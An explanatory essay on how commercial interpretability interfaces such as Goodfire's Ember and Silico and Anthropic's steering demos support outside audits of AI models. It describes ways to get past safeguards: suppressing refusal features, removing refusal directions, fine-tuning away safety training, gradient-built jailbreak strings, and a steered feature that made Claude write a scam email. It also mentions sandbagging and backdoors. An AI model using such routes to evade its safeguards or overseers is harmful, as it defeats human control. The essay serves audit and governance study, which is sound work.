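# Commercial interpretability interfaces and who can audit frontier AI models

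## What an interpretability interface shows and what an audit needs

An interpretability interface is a hosted service that lets outside users inspect, and sometimes change, what happens inside an AI model without giving them the model's weights (the learned numbers, usually billions, that determine how it behaves). The host, which runs the service, may be a different organisation from the developer, which trained the model. The company Goodfire offered a commercial interface of this kind, Ember, to the public from 2024 to 2026.

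These services bear on the problem in AI governance of how outsiders can check what a company says about its models. An audit is an assessment, by someone independent of the developer, of whether a model or company meets a stated claim or standard. Audits are most needed for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but many of their developers don't release the weights. Outsiders can usually do little more with such a closed model than send it text and read its replies. An interface to its internals would let them see more. An interface adds less for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. It reduces the skill, time and hardware needed to examine the model's internals, but a determined researcher could examine them without it.

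### Activations, features and steering

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In a large model, each list has thousands of numbers, and a single number seldom represents anything a person could name.

Much research therefore looks for directions, which are particular mixtures of the entries. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from two hypotheses. The first is that networks represent concepts as directions. The second is that they fit in more concepts than they have entries by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A feature is a direction that tends to correspond to a concept people can name.

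The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a much simpler network that researchers train on the model's activations. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature in a learned dictionary is present. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that strength and adds up the results to reconstruct the original activations. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the active features, so the SAE learns to represent each token's activations with only a few features.

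A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the activations for one token are just three numbers, h = (3, 4, 0.5), and the dictionary has two features. The first responds to text about bridges and has the direction d₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The second responds to apologies and has the direction d₂ = (0, 0, 1). Let the encoder multiply h by each direction entry by entry, add up the products, subtract 1, and replace any negative result with zero:

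- bridges: (0.6 × 3) + (0.8 × 4) + (0 × 0.5) − 1 = 4
- apologies: (0 × 3) + (0 × 4) + (1 × 0.5) − 1 = −0.5, which becomes 0

The SAE represents this token with a single feature, "bridges", at strength 4. The decoder rebuilds the activations as 4 × d₁ = (2.4, 3.2, 0), which is close to h but leaves a remainder of (0.6, 0.8, 0.5). This remainder is part of what the model computed that the dictionary does not explain.

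Steering means adding to the activations, or subtracting from them, while the model runs. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) describes the standard form, in which the researcher adds a feature's decoder direction to the model's internal state. With a chosen strength α, this is h' = h + αd. Take the apology direction and α = 3:

h' = (3, 4, 0.5) + 3 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 3.5)

If the encoder runs again on h', the bridge feature stays at 4 and the apology feature rises from 0 to 2.5. The model computes its remaining layers from h', so if the apology feature is labeled correctly, the model's text should become apologetic. A negative α pushes in the opposite direction.

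Real dictionaries have far more features than the activations have entries. *DECODE* (2026) gives a typical size of 16,384 to 262,144 features. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic built dictionaries of up to about 34 million features for the company's own closed model, Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the originals, so the dictionaries failed to capture up to 35 per cent.

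Finding out what a feature means takes both reading its activations and steering the model with it. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet became active when a programmer had misspelt a variable as "rihgt", in Python and two other programming languages, but not when the same misspelling appeared in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs. These observations showed only a correlation between the feature and code errors. Templeton and colleagues then forced the feature to a high value on correct code, and the model produced an error message for a nonexistent fault. When they forced it strongly negative on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the fault.

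Researchers can find steering directions without an SAE. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes how to compute them directly and add them to a model without changing its weights. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages over hundreds of contrasting pairs of examples to get a cleaner direction. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as lying, in the activations. Both methods require access to the activations, which an interface does not provide if it returns only the names and strengths of the host's features.

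### Four kinds of access

Most of the terms for an auditor's level of access come from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), whose *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* is also where the present debate starts. They adapted black-box, grey-box and white-box access from software testing and added outside-the-box access, which covers the company's records and so can accompany any of the other three. They also named a useful intermediate case, "de facto" white-box access, in which an auditor can run any computation on the model remotely but cannot copy its weights.

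| Access | What the auditor gets | Typical example | Audit work it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | The usual commercial API | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated searches over inputs |
| Grey-box | Some internals | An API that returns log-probabilities; a feature interface | Attacks guided by the probabilities; reading and steering whatever features the host offers |
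| De facto white-box | Any computation, run remotely | A research API built for auditors | Gradient-based attacks, study of mechanisms, fine-tuning |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients | A weight download | All of the above, with no host in between |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results | Records that a developer opens to an auditor | Checking methods and data, aiming tests at likely faults |

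An application programming interface (API) lets other software send requests to a model. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Gradients measure how a small change in one number would change the result. An attacker can use them to calculate which way to alter an input, while a black-box tester has to guess.

A feature interface falls between grey-box access and the levels above it in the scheme used by Casper and colleagues. Their definition of grey-box access includes activations, but their chart of audit techniques lists only probability-guided attacks at that level and places interpretability work at higher levels. A service that returns features and accepts steering commands offers more than log-probabilities, but an auditor cannot compute gradients through it or retrain the model unless the host adds those functions. Downloadable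 weights give the fullest access to the model itself but may come with no outside-the-box access, since a developer can publish them and keep the training data, code and internal test results private.

### Why output tests can mislead

When Casper and colleagues wrote, all publicly known outside audits of the leading models had been black-box. Such testing can prove that a fault exists by finding a harmful answer, but their basic objection is that finding none proves very little, because there are too many possible inputs to try and the tester has to guess which ones matter. The faults that testers miss are often the worrying ones, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that change the model's behaviour).

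A developer who knows what an auditor will ask can adjust the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. A black-box tester also cannot separate the model from the filters around it, so a refusal may come from either. Asking the model to explain its decisions does not help much, because language models' explanations tend not to match the computation that produced the answer.

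White-box access lets an auditor run more kinds of tests. With gradients, an auditor can construct inputs that a human tester would be very unlikely to find, including nonsensical-looking strings that defeat a model's safeguards. Researchers created several of the most effective attacks on closed models in 2023 this way, building them on an open-weight model and then trying them on the closed one. An auditor can also attack the activations directly, which sometimes exposes failures that are hard to trigger through text. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can show whether a dangerous ability is gone or only suppressed. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples has been enough to undo safety training almost entirely.

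Their example for interpretability is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might suspect that a model answers differently once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. With black-box tests, the auditor can only collect pairs of answers and compare them. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a classifier to read the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do this, the model has no information about the user's politics to tailor its answers to. This reasoning is sound, but it helps least with capable models, where an auditor would most want it. A capable model will usually carry the information, since the user has just typed it, and a classifier that succeeds shows only that the information is present. To learn whether the model acts on it, the auditor has to steer the activations along the direction the classifier found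 and see if the answers change.

Outside-the-box access helps an auditor answer questions that a model's outputs and weights don't settle well. If the auditor learns that the people who rated the model's answers during training came from one narrow group, they know which biases to look for. If they learn that the company has already tested for one danger, they can spend the time on another.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should be guaranteed at least black-box access, because the evidence it produces can be firmly attributed to the system. A discriminatory answer is itself evidence, whereas an active feature is evidence only under an interpretation that the developer can dispute. Black-box tests are also cheaper, and they still work when the developer changes the model's design. Cen and Alur accept that these tests cannot reveal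 a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. They suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, which means stating the claim, deciding who bears the burden of proof, and requesting whatever further access the evidence requires.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Queries may well be enough to support a claim that a hiring tool treats two groups alike, but they are a poor way to establish that a model is not hiding an ability. The case for inside access in the second kind of audit has grown since 2024. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Auditors learn less from the text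 when a model does more of its work without writing it down. Auditing practice has changed more slowly, and in January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and publicly accessible products.

### Access without leaks

Developers usually justify refusing deeper access by saying that weights or trade secrets could leak. Before the audit debate began, *Structured access* (2022) proposed addressing that worry with a controlled interface that would let outside researchers run interpretability tools on models they could not copy. Casper and colleagues sort the possible safeguards into technical, physical and legal ones.

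The technical safeguard is an API that gives de facto white-box access. In one version, auditors develop their tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to be run on the real model and data. It is hard to decide what such an API may return. A small subset of the weights is probably harmless to share, but certain products of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the parameters. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure in which a developer can object to a particular request and have someone rule on the objection. The physical safeguard is a secure room on the developer's premises. As a precedent, they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. The legal safeguards, taken from financial auditing, are confidentiality clauses, fixed terms of engagement, and rules against conflicts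 of interest.

They argue that with these safeguards in place, the risk of a leak falls to roughly the level that companies already accept from their own employees. That seems plausible for a few vetted auditors under contract, but less obviously true for an interface open to any paying customer, which has no physical safeguard and only terms of service as a legal one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) includes among its open questions how each form of access affects model theft and misuse.

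### What an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues call deep access necessary but not sufficient, and newer proposals grade more than how much of the model auditors can see. For example, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades information and time on separate scales. Four needs matter most in judging an access arrangement: access to the right model, freedom to choose the questions, confidence that the answers are true, and freedom to publish. An arrangement can fully meet one of these needs without meeting another at all.

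An auditor needs to see the right model, meaning the system the claim is about. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to verify that the model they test, including its configuration, matches what the company has deployed. They also want auditors to have access to versions without safety guardrails, to learn how bad things could get if the guardrails failed, and they want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally. Developers update their systems so often that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Even an excellent interface to last year's open-weight model does not meet this need for a closed model released this month, though it may teach auditors a lot about method.

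An auditor's freedom to choose questions depends partly on its contract. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own metrics and methods, and to change the scope if they find something unexpected. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes member firms as carrying out outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the firms considerable discretion. A feature interface also imposes a technical limit, because an auditor can ask only about features in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on a single middle layer, using text that included no conversations in the finished model's format, and thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature.

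Confidence that the answers are true is the hardest of the four to secure. The model may underperform on purpose in a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and the company may leave things out. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. With a remote interface, the user also has to trust that the numbers on the screen came from the stated model.

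Dictionaries contain too many features for people to label by hand, so language models write the labels, and *DECODE* notes that these can misdescribe what a feature does. A single concept may also be split across several features. In a fault known as absorption, a feature that seems to track a concept fails to activate in arbitrary cases where another feature activates instead. An auditor who sees no activation in a "deception" feature may be looking at one of these cases. Templeton and colleagues showed that strong activation of the features they studied usually meant the concept was present. They had much more trouble measuring whether a feature activates every time its concept appears, which an auditor needs to know to certify that something is absent.

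Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were common and others rare, as in real models, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common, although the reconstructed activations captured about 71 per cent of the variance. The best design recovered 43 per cent. This is a problem for auditors, who mostly look for rare things. The team then trained SAEs on real models with key parts of the SAEs frozen at random values. These scored about as well as normal SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour. This casts more doubt on the scores than on the features, but it leaves auditors without a standard way to certify that an SAE's features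 are good.

Steering provides a partial check, because a feature that changes behaviour in the expected way is at least connected to that behaviour. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) finds that SAEs can beat simple baselines at steering, which they had failed to do in a series of earlier results. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) says more cautiously that SAE directions "sometimes" work for controlling a model. The field has meanwhile lowered its aims. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Lindsey describes a similar turn at Anthropic, from seeking a full account of a model's mechanisms to monitoring models and investigating specific misbehaviour.

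Other people benefit from an audit only if the auditor is free to publish the results. Developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and according to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Some redaction is reasonable, and Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for disputes over how much. Terms of service written to stop misuse can make researchers without a contract fear losing their accounts or facing legal action over good-faith testing. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) says that many researchers do not report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. If the host of an interface is not the developer, an auditor may have to satisfy two sets of terms before publishing.

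## Goodfire's Ember: a public feature interface, 2024 to 2026

Goodfire ran Ember, but Meta had trained the two language models on it, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Meta had already published the models' weights, so Ember saved people work rather than giving them access to a closed model. The larger model's 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, while a typical data-centre graphics processor (GPU) of the time had 80 gigabytes of memory. Without Ember, a researcher would have needed at least two of these GPUs, an SAE for that model, and labels for the SAE's features. Ember supplied all of this to anyone with an API key.

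### From launch to closing

Goodfire launched Ember on 23 December 2024 and called it the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. The early users it named were Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, and two firms that test AI models, Apollo Research and Haize Labs. In the talk *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, Bissell (2025), then on Goodfire's technical staff, reported that Rakuten used Ember to detect personal information in a multilingual chatbot. Haize Labs used it for red teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its faults.

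Goodfire released the SAEs themselves on 10 January 2025. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, the 70B model's SAE reads layer 50 and represents a token with about 121 active features, while the 8B model's SAE reads layer 19 and uses about 91. The release helped anyone who wanted to use Ember's output as evidence, because a sceptic could now download Meta's weights and Goodfire's SAE, run the same text through both, and compare the numbers with Ember's.

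By April 2025, Goodfire was describing Ember as a general platform for many kinds of AI model. It also built Paint With Ember, a demo in which users placed an image model's internal concepts on a canvas, such as a pyramid in one corner and a wave in another, and the model drew a matching picture. Goodfire deprecated the SAE demo and the API in February 2026, according to the published write-up of Bissell's talk. The painting demo is also no longer available.

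After Ember's hosting ended, users could still run the two Llama models themselves because the weights and SAEs were already public. Someone who had saved an Ember experiment could reproduce it from the file of feature edits by rebuilding the setup on rented hardware. If Ember had been the only means of studying a closed model's internals, ending the hosting would have ended outside research on them, including any rechecking of earlier findings.

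### A session on Ember

Goodfire's *Quickstart*, the introductory guide for programmers, takes the user through roughly these steps:

1. Choose a model and create a "variant" of it. A variant is a record of edits that the service applies while the model runs. The weights stay as they are.
2. Find features. The user can search the labels by meaning, so that a search for "funny" returns features with related labels. The user can also supply two contrasting sets of conversations and ask which features separate them, or describe the desired behaviour and let a function called Auto Steer pick both the features and their strengths.
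3. Set strengths. In the guide's example, the user sets two joke features to 0.5.
4. Add conditions, if wanted. The user can tell the model to be funny only while it is talking like a pirate, or to stop writing altogether if the pirate features rise above 0.75.
5. Send a prompt and read the reply.
6. Inspect the conversation. The service lists the most active features, for the whole text or for one token, and can export the feature strengths as a table for training a classifier.

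Ember accepted requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so an auditor could run an existing set of test questions on the edited and unedited models with little new code. Of the three ways to find features, contrasting examples suit an auditor best, because the auditor supplies them and they can turn up a relevant feature even when its label is misleading. A label search is only as reliable as the labels, and Auto Steer leaves the choice of evidence to the host.

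In a live demonstration, Bissell gave a Llama model an email address and told it to keep the address confidential. The model agreed, but gave out the address when asked for it a moment later. Bissell then selected the word "confidential" in the conversation to see which features were active there. Their labels referred to professionalism, taking matters seriously, and sensitive or protected information. After Bissell raised the sensitive-information feature by about 60 per cent, the model refused to reveal the address.

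Anyone could have found this fault by chatting with the model, but the interface added a clue to the cause and a way to test it. One refusal is weak evidence of the cause, because turning up many other features might also have disrupted the answer. An auditor would want to repeat the test with differently worded questions, try unrelated features at the same strength, and check that the edited model still shares the information it is supposed to.

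### What Goodfire controlled

Goodfire's choices determined what Ember's users could see of the model. The company chose the layer, trained the dictionary, supplied the labels and decided which features to leave out. In a safety statement published on launch day, Goodfire said it had removed features associated with harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviours. It also filtered users' inputs and the models' outputs. Safety researchers who wanted to study the removed features could request access by email, and Goodfire promised to evaluate each request carefully.

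One of Goodfire's demonstrations shows the reason for removing these features. Its engineers built a version of a Llama model that detected the internal pattern of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, and turned up the model's refusal feature whenever the pattern appeared. They tested it on prompts from StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests, and reported that the model became drastically harder to jailbreak without becoming slower, more expensive or less capable. But users can usually turn a feature down as well as up, and someone who suppresses refusal, or amplifies a feature for malicious behaviour, may not need a jailbreak prompt. Removing such features from a public service takes away this ready-made control, though the demonstration doesn't show how well filters of this kind prevent misuse.

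However, safety auditors often want exactly these features. Suppose a model answers a question about making a poison. It may have failed to recognise the request as dangerous, or it may have recognised the danger and answered anyway. The replies can look identical, but the first fault calls for better recognition and the second for better training on when to refuse. Checking whether a feature for dangerous content was active could help an auditor tell which fault occurred. Brundage and colleagues also recommend finding out how badly a model could behave if its safeguards failed, which gives an auditor just as much reason to turn the harmful features up.

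A host could separate these two uses by letting people read a harmful feature but not steer with it. Reading is safer because it doesn't change what the model does. It still carries some risk, since an attacker could reword a request until the feature for dangerous content stopped responding, then try that wording on a product that uses a similar detector. But read-only access would have been enough for the poison example, at much lower risk than full control.

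The removals also made empty search results in Ember hard to interpret. If a search for a harmful concept returned nothing, the model might not represent the concept, the SAE might have missed it, or Goodfire might have removed it. Goodfire's safety statement listed categories, not individual features, and reasonable people could disagree about whether flattery or concealment, for example, counts as a malicious behaviour. The text filters caused a problem familiar from black-box testing, because a refusal could come from either the model or the filter.

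These rules were a mild inconvenience for a determined auditor of Llama. A researcher whose request Goodfire turned down could still download the weights and train a new SAE, or compute a steering direction without one. Goodfire also had no obvious stake in whether Meta's models looked good. The same rules would matter far more if a developer hosted the interface to its own closed model. The developer would decide which of the model's worst features outsiders could see, and anyone who wanted to see the rest would have to tell it what they were looking for.

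### Seeing a model through someone else's SAE

Suppose Goodfire had removed nothing and granted every request. An auditor would still have been studying Goodfire's SAE as much as Meta's model.

Goodfire said it had checked its SAEs on the usual measures of sparsity (how few features they use) and fidelity (how closely they reconstruct the activations), but it gave figures only for sparsity. To score how well the features worked for steering, the company also amplified features for behaviours such as "talk like a pirate", melancholy and anxiety, and had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate the replies from 0 to 10 for coherence and relevance. This is a sensible test for a product that changes a chatbot's manner, but it is weak evidence that the dictionary contains the features an auditor needs. Unlike a pirate voice, a hidden trigger is rare in the training text and hard to spot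 in the output, and tests on artificial data by Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs mostly recover common features and miss rare ones.

Each dictionary also covered a single layer. If the larger Llama model computes something at layer 60, a dictionary for layer 50 can show at most the inputs to that computation. Goodfire's SAEs had an advantage over the Anthropic dictionaries described in the previous section because they grew out of earlier work that trained on real chatbot conversations, which Anthropic's training text left out. That helps with a chatbot, but it is less clear whether it helps with a model that is writing software or running tools, where the text looks quite different.

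The part of a token's activations that the dictionary fails to explain can matter more than its size suggests, as the toy SAE from the previous section shows. It represented a token with activations (3, 4, 0.5) as bridges at strength 4 and apologies at zero. If that token came from a faintly apologetic sentence, and a token with activations (3, 4, 0) came from a neutral one, the SAE would represent both the same way, because the second token's apology score of 0 − 1 also becomes zero.

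A probe trained on the activations can separate these tokens by checking whether the third number is above 0.25, but no classifier that sees only the features can. An SAE calculates its features from the activations, so the features can't hold any information about the token that the activations lack, and they usually hold less. So with enough labelled examples and a suitable design, a probe on the activations should do at least as well as a classifier built on the features.

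One advantage of features is that people can read the resulting classifier. Goodfire trained a small decision tree to judge the tone of financial text using three features from Llama 3.1 8B, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". It was right 75 per cent of the time. Anyone can see from the labels what the tree uses and what it leaves out, such as lawsuits. Goodfire suggested that such classifiers might be faster and cheaper than prompting or fine-tuning a model, but it reported no comparison with a probe on the raw activations. Ember users could not easily make that comparison themselves, because the exports described in the *Quickstart* contain feature strengths, not activations.

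Goodfire has used both SAE features and probes. Its detector of personal information for Rakuten used SAE features. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score without doing the task properly. This problem is harder and closer to auditing. These examples don't prove that either method is better in general, but an auditor with only a feature interface could not have used probes.

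Wrong labels are a further source of error, and Ember made the problem worse because its search relied on them. Users could easily miss a relevant feature that was mislabelled, or pick an irrelevant one because its label seemed to fit. They could check a label by steering the feature. In Bissell's session, steering the feature labelled as sensitive information did at least affect the disclosure of such information.

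Even that check has a weakness, which Goodfire understood only later. Users of the Ember demo noticed that steering had a "sweet spot", since too little did nothing and too much produced gibberish. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, attributed this to the shape of the model's concepts in *Thinking in Silico*, a summer 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. An SAE treats each concept as a single direction with a strength, but models seem to store some concepts as curves, with the days of the week arranged in a circle.

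If the seven days are spaced equally around a circle of radius 1, Monday and Friday are three steps apart going the shorter way, or about 154 degrees. Steering from one to the other in a straight line cuts across the circle, and the halfway point is cos(77°) ≈ 0.22 from the centre. No day lies there, and the model has seldom if ever had activations like these, so its output breaks down. Following the curve would pass through Saturday and Sunday and stay among activations that the model can use. So if an auditor turns up a feature and the output doesn't change or becomes incoherent, that is only weak evidence that the concept doesn't matter to the model's behaviour.

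Some of Goodfire's researchers now doubt that anyone needs a dictionary. SAEs became popular because individual neurons (the units inside a network that each compute one number) appeared to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks run out of neurons and pack unrelated concepts together, so researchers need a second model to separate them. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this misreads the evidence. In the image model that much of the early work relied on, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with model size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 per cent did.

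*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) extends the case to language models, finding that their neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis, and Balsam had guessed a few months earlier that different parts of a model would need different tools. If the hypothesis holds up, it would help auditors, because two people with the same weights can compute the same neuron values without trusting anyone's dictionary. They would still need trustworthy descriptions of what the neurons do. The proposal also shows how provisional the evidence from a feature interface is, since less than two years after Ember's launch, researchers at Goodfire were arguing for a different basic unit.

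### What its users found

Of the uses of Ember that Goodfire publicised, Haize Labs' red teaming comes closest to an audit. Goodfire said the collaboration demonstrated that steering can probe a model's behaviour and identify vulnerabilities. Rakuten's detector was a product safeguard. Goodfire also said in its launch post that early partners had improved models' scores on safety benchmarks by activating relevant features, which repairs a model rather than assessing it. An audit would have involved an independent body using Ember to check a claim that Meta had made about Llama, which Goodfire did not describe in any of these cases.

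This is partly a matter of which models Ember offered. Many companies can build products on Llama 3.3 70B, so a vulnerability in it is worth knowing about. But each product may add its own fine-tuning, instructions and filters, and a finding about the original model may not apply to it. Llama remained useful for research, and according to the notes to Balsam's interview, the 70B model was still yielding new findings.

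### Silico

Goodfire's Ember let a person look up features and adjust them, whereas its successor, Silico, uses AI agents to plan and run experiments on a model. The agents report the results along with the code, so that the user can check each step. Silico, which Balsam described as "AIs that can debug other AIs", started as an internal tool.

Goodfire's agents have examined a wide range of models. In a one-day internal event, staff used them to build classifiers that detect biological risks in protein models. Separately, they removed half the parameters of some robotics and biology models without losing performance. An outside user, the researcher Cameron Berg, inserted concepts into models' activations and asked the models about them. The models apparently failed to detect whether anything had been inserted, but accurately identified the concept when asked what it was. Such experiments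 were previously difficult for outsiders to run on the largest models because of the engineering involved.

Silico is aimed at people who have a model's weights. Goodfire's spring 2026 product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, offered access on request to companies training or fine-tuning their own models. Customers need the weights because Silico's agents read activations anywhere in the network, edit weights and retrain the model, which they can only do if the model is running on computers they control. When Balsam gave the interview, the agents were all closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A customer could therefore use Silico to have Claude study an open-weight model, but not to study Claude itself. To study a closed model, Goodfire needs the developer's agreement, as in its later work inside OpenAI.

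Silico does, however, work with open-weight models much closer to the frontier than those Ember supported. Goodfire says it can train and study models with more than a trillion parameters, and it has trained safeguards against hacking on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, passed on a figure of 2.8 trillion parameters for K3. Even at one byte per weight, the model would fill the memory of thirty-five 80-gigabyte processors. Such a model is free to download, but few independent auditors could run it, let alone examine it, without a service like Silico.

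Goodfire has also used its methods to check training data before training. In what it calls predictive data debugging, researchers run a fine-tuning dataset through a model and see which concepts become active, on the theory that training on the data will strengthen those concepts. If an unwanted concept appears, they can trace it to particular examples and remove them. An auditor could use this to check whether a company's data was likely to make a model more sycophantic, but would need the company's data as well as the model's weights.

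At launch Silico cost $1,000 a month, which The Cognitive Revolution described as the price per seat for enterprise customers. It compared this with Goodfire's research contracts, in which Goodfire's engineers work with the client and the bill can reach seven figures. Balsam said that the subscription should cover five to ten autonomous experiments a week, depending on their size, and that customers could exchange their credits for GPU time or connect their own computers and pay nothing for computing. Everyone paid half price for the first two months. Grants gave researchers, particularly in the life sciences and AI safety, access "for at least some period of time". The grants were generous for a start-up that, by Balsam's account, was not making significant money on the subscriptions, but an auditor who has to repeat an audit for every new version of a model needs lasting access.

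Goodfire still restricts what people can do, but the restriction now applies to projects instead of features. Balsam said that Silico's safeguards include language models that review activity and monitors that read activations, but would not describe all of them because that would make them easier to evade. As an example of a rule that depends on model size, Balsam said that users can remove the refusal direction from an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, since this is unlikely to hurt anyone, but can't strip the safeguards from a capable model with trillions of parameters, which could do real damage. The distinction is reasonable, but it limits work on the models auditors could learn the most from. Someone who wants to know what a model like Kimi K3 would do without its refusals would have to persuade Goodfire to make an exception or find another way to run it.

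## Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude and Beta Steering API

Ember let people steer models they could also download. In 2024, Anthropic gave outsiders a limited ability to steer one of its closed models, first in a public demo with a single fixed setting and then in a trial for selected developers.

### One feature, open to everyone

In May 2024, the same week it published its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic released a version of the model on its public chat site with one feature amplified. The feature responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the demo stayed online for 24 hours. When users asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Willison wrote in a blog post, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, that he asked the model to name a pet pelican and its first suggestion was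 "Golden Gate".

Anyone could talk to this model, but users could not see or change the strength of the feature, or choose a different one. Auditors would call this black-box access to an altered model. Anthropic stressed that it had not retrained Claude or given it a hidden instruction to act like a bridge. The research behind the demo makes this credible, but users could not have confirmed it from the replies. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a later attempt to recreate the demo with an open-weight model, found that steering worked less well than telling the model what to do in its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). A chatbot that keeps bringing up a bridge is therefore poor evidence that anyone has changed its activations.

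The Golden Gate Claude demo showed that a developer can offer the public a steered version of a closed model without releasing its weights.

### The Beta Steering API

The Beta Steering API let developers adjust features themselves. They applied through a sign-up form, on which Anthropic promised successful applicants access to "a subset of Claude's internal features", documentation, example code and possibly a chat channel shared with its staff. A few testers had started by late June 2024, but wider access was still only a hope. Albert (2024), then Anthropic's head of developer relations, said in *What's new from Anthropic and what's next* that the testers could find features and clamp them, which means holding them at a chosen value.

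Each condition on the form affects at least one of four things an auditor needs: access to the right model, freedom to choose the questions, confidence in the answers, and freedom to publish.

| Condition | Need affected | Effect on an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic selects applicants, giving priority partly on who they are and what they plan to do | Questions | Anthropic learns the plan before it decides on access |
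| Testers get only some features | Questions, confidence | A missing feature may be missing from the model, the dictionary or just the selection |
| Experiments only, with no use in customers' products | Right model | Little is lost, but the auditor can't see how steering works in a real product |
| Anthropic may monitor what testers do | Questions, confidence | Anthropic could correct the answers an auditor tests and leave the underlying fault |
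| Anthropic may revoke access at any time and for any reason, and may change or end the service | Confidence, publishing | An auditor who publishes something embarrassing may be unable to repeat the test when challenged |
| No attempts to cause harm or bypass Claude's ethical training | Questions | Many adversarial tests are off limits |
| Participation is not confidential, and Anthropic invites testers to share what they build | Publishing | Better than the confidential contracts common in auditing |
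| Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service apply | Questions, publishing | An auditor has to follow the same rules as a customer |

Anthropic did not say on the form which Claude model testers would steer. It was presumably Claude 3 Sonnet, since Anthropic had published research on that model's features. Anthropic sold Claude 3 Sonnet commercially, so testers would have learned more about Anthropic's products from studying it than from studying Llama. But Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet the week before Albert's talk, and findings about the older model might not have held for the new one.

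Testers also had to trust that the API applied the feature they picked at the strength they set, because only Anthropic could rerun an experiment on Claude without the API.

The rule about harm and ethical training would have prohibited much of what adversarial testers do. Its first half allows some of this testing, because a scam email that never leaves the laboratory harms nobody, but the second half forbids any attempt to bypass the training, whatever the reason. Anthropic's researchers had just done this. As VentureBeat reported, Claude would normally refuse to write an email asking someone to send money, but it wrote one when the researchers strongly activated a feature that responds to scam emails. An auditor could learn from this that safety training had suppressed the ability without removing it. On a plain reading, an outsider who repeated the experiment through the API would have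 broken the agreement.

Other tests would have been safe, such as checking whether a feature shifts the model's political answers or makes it worse at arithmetic. Anthropic could also have made private exceptions, much as Goodfire invited safety researchers to ask for the features it had removed from Ember, but the form did not mention any. The rule suits the people the API was designed for, who wanted to build things with steering, but an auditor would need written permission to try to defeat the safeguards and rules for handling the resulting output.

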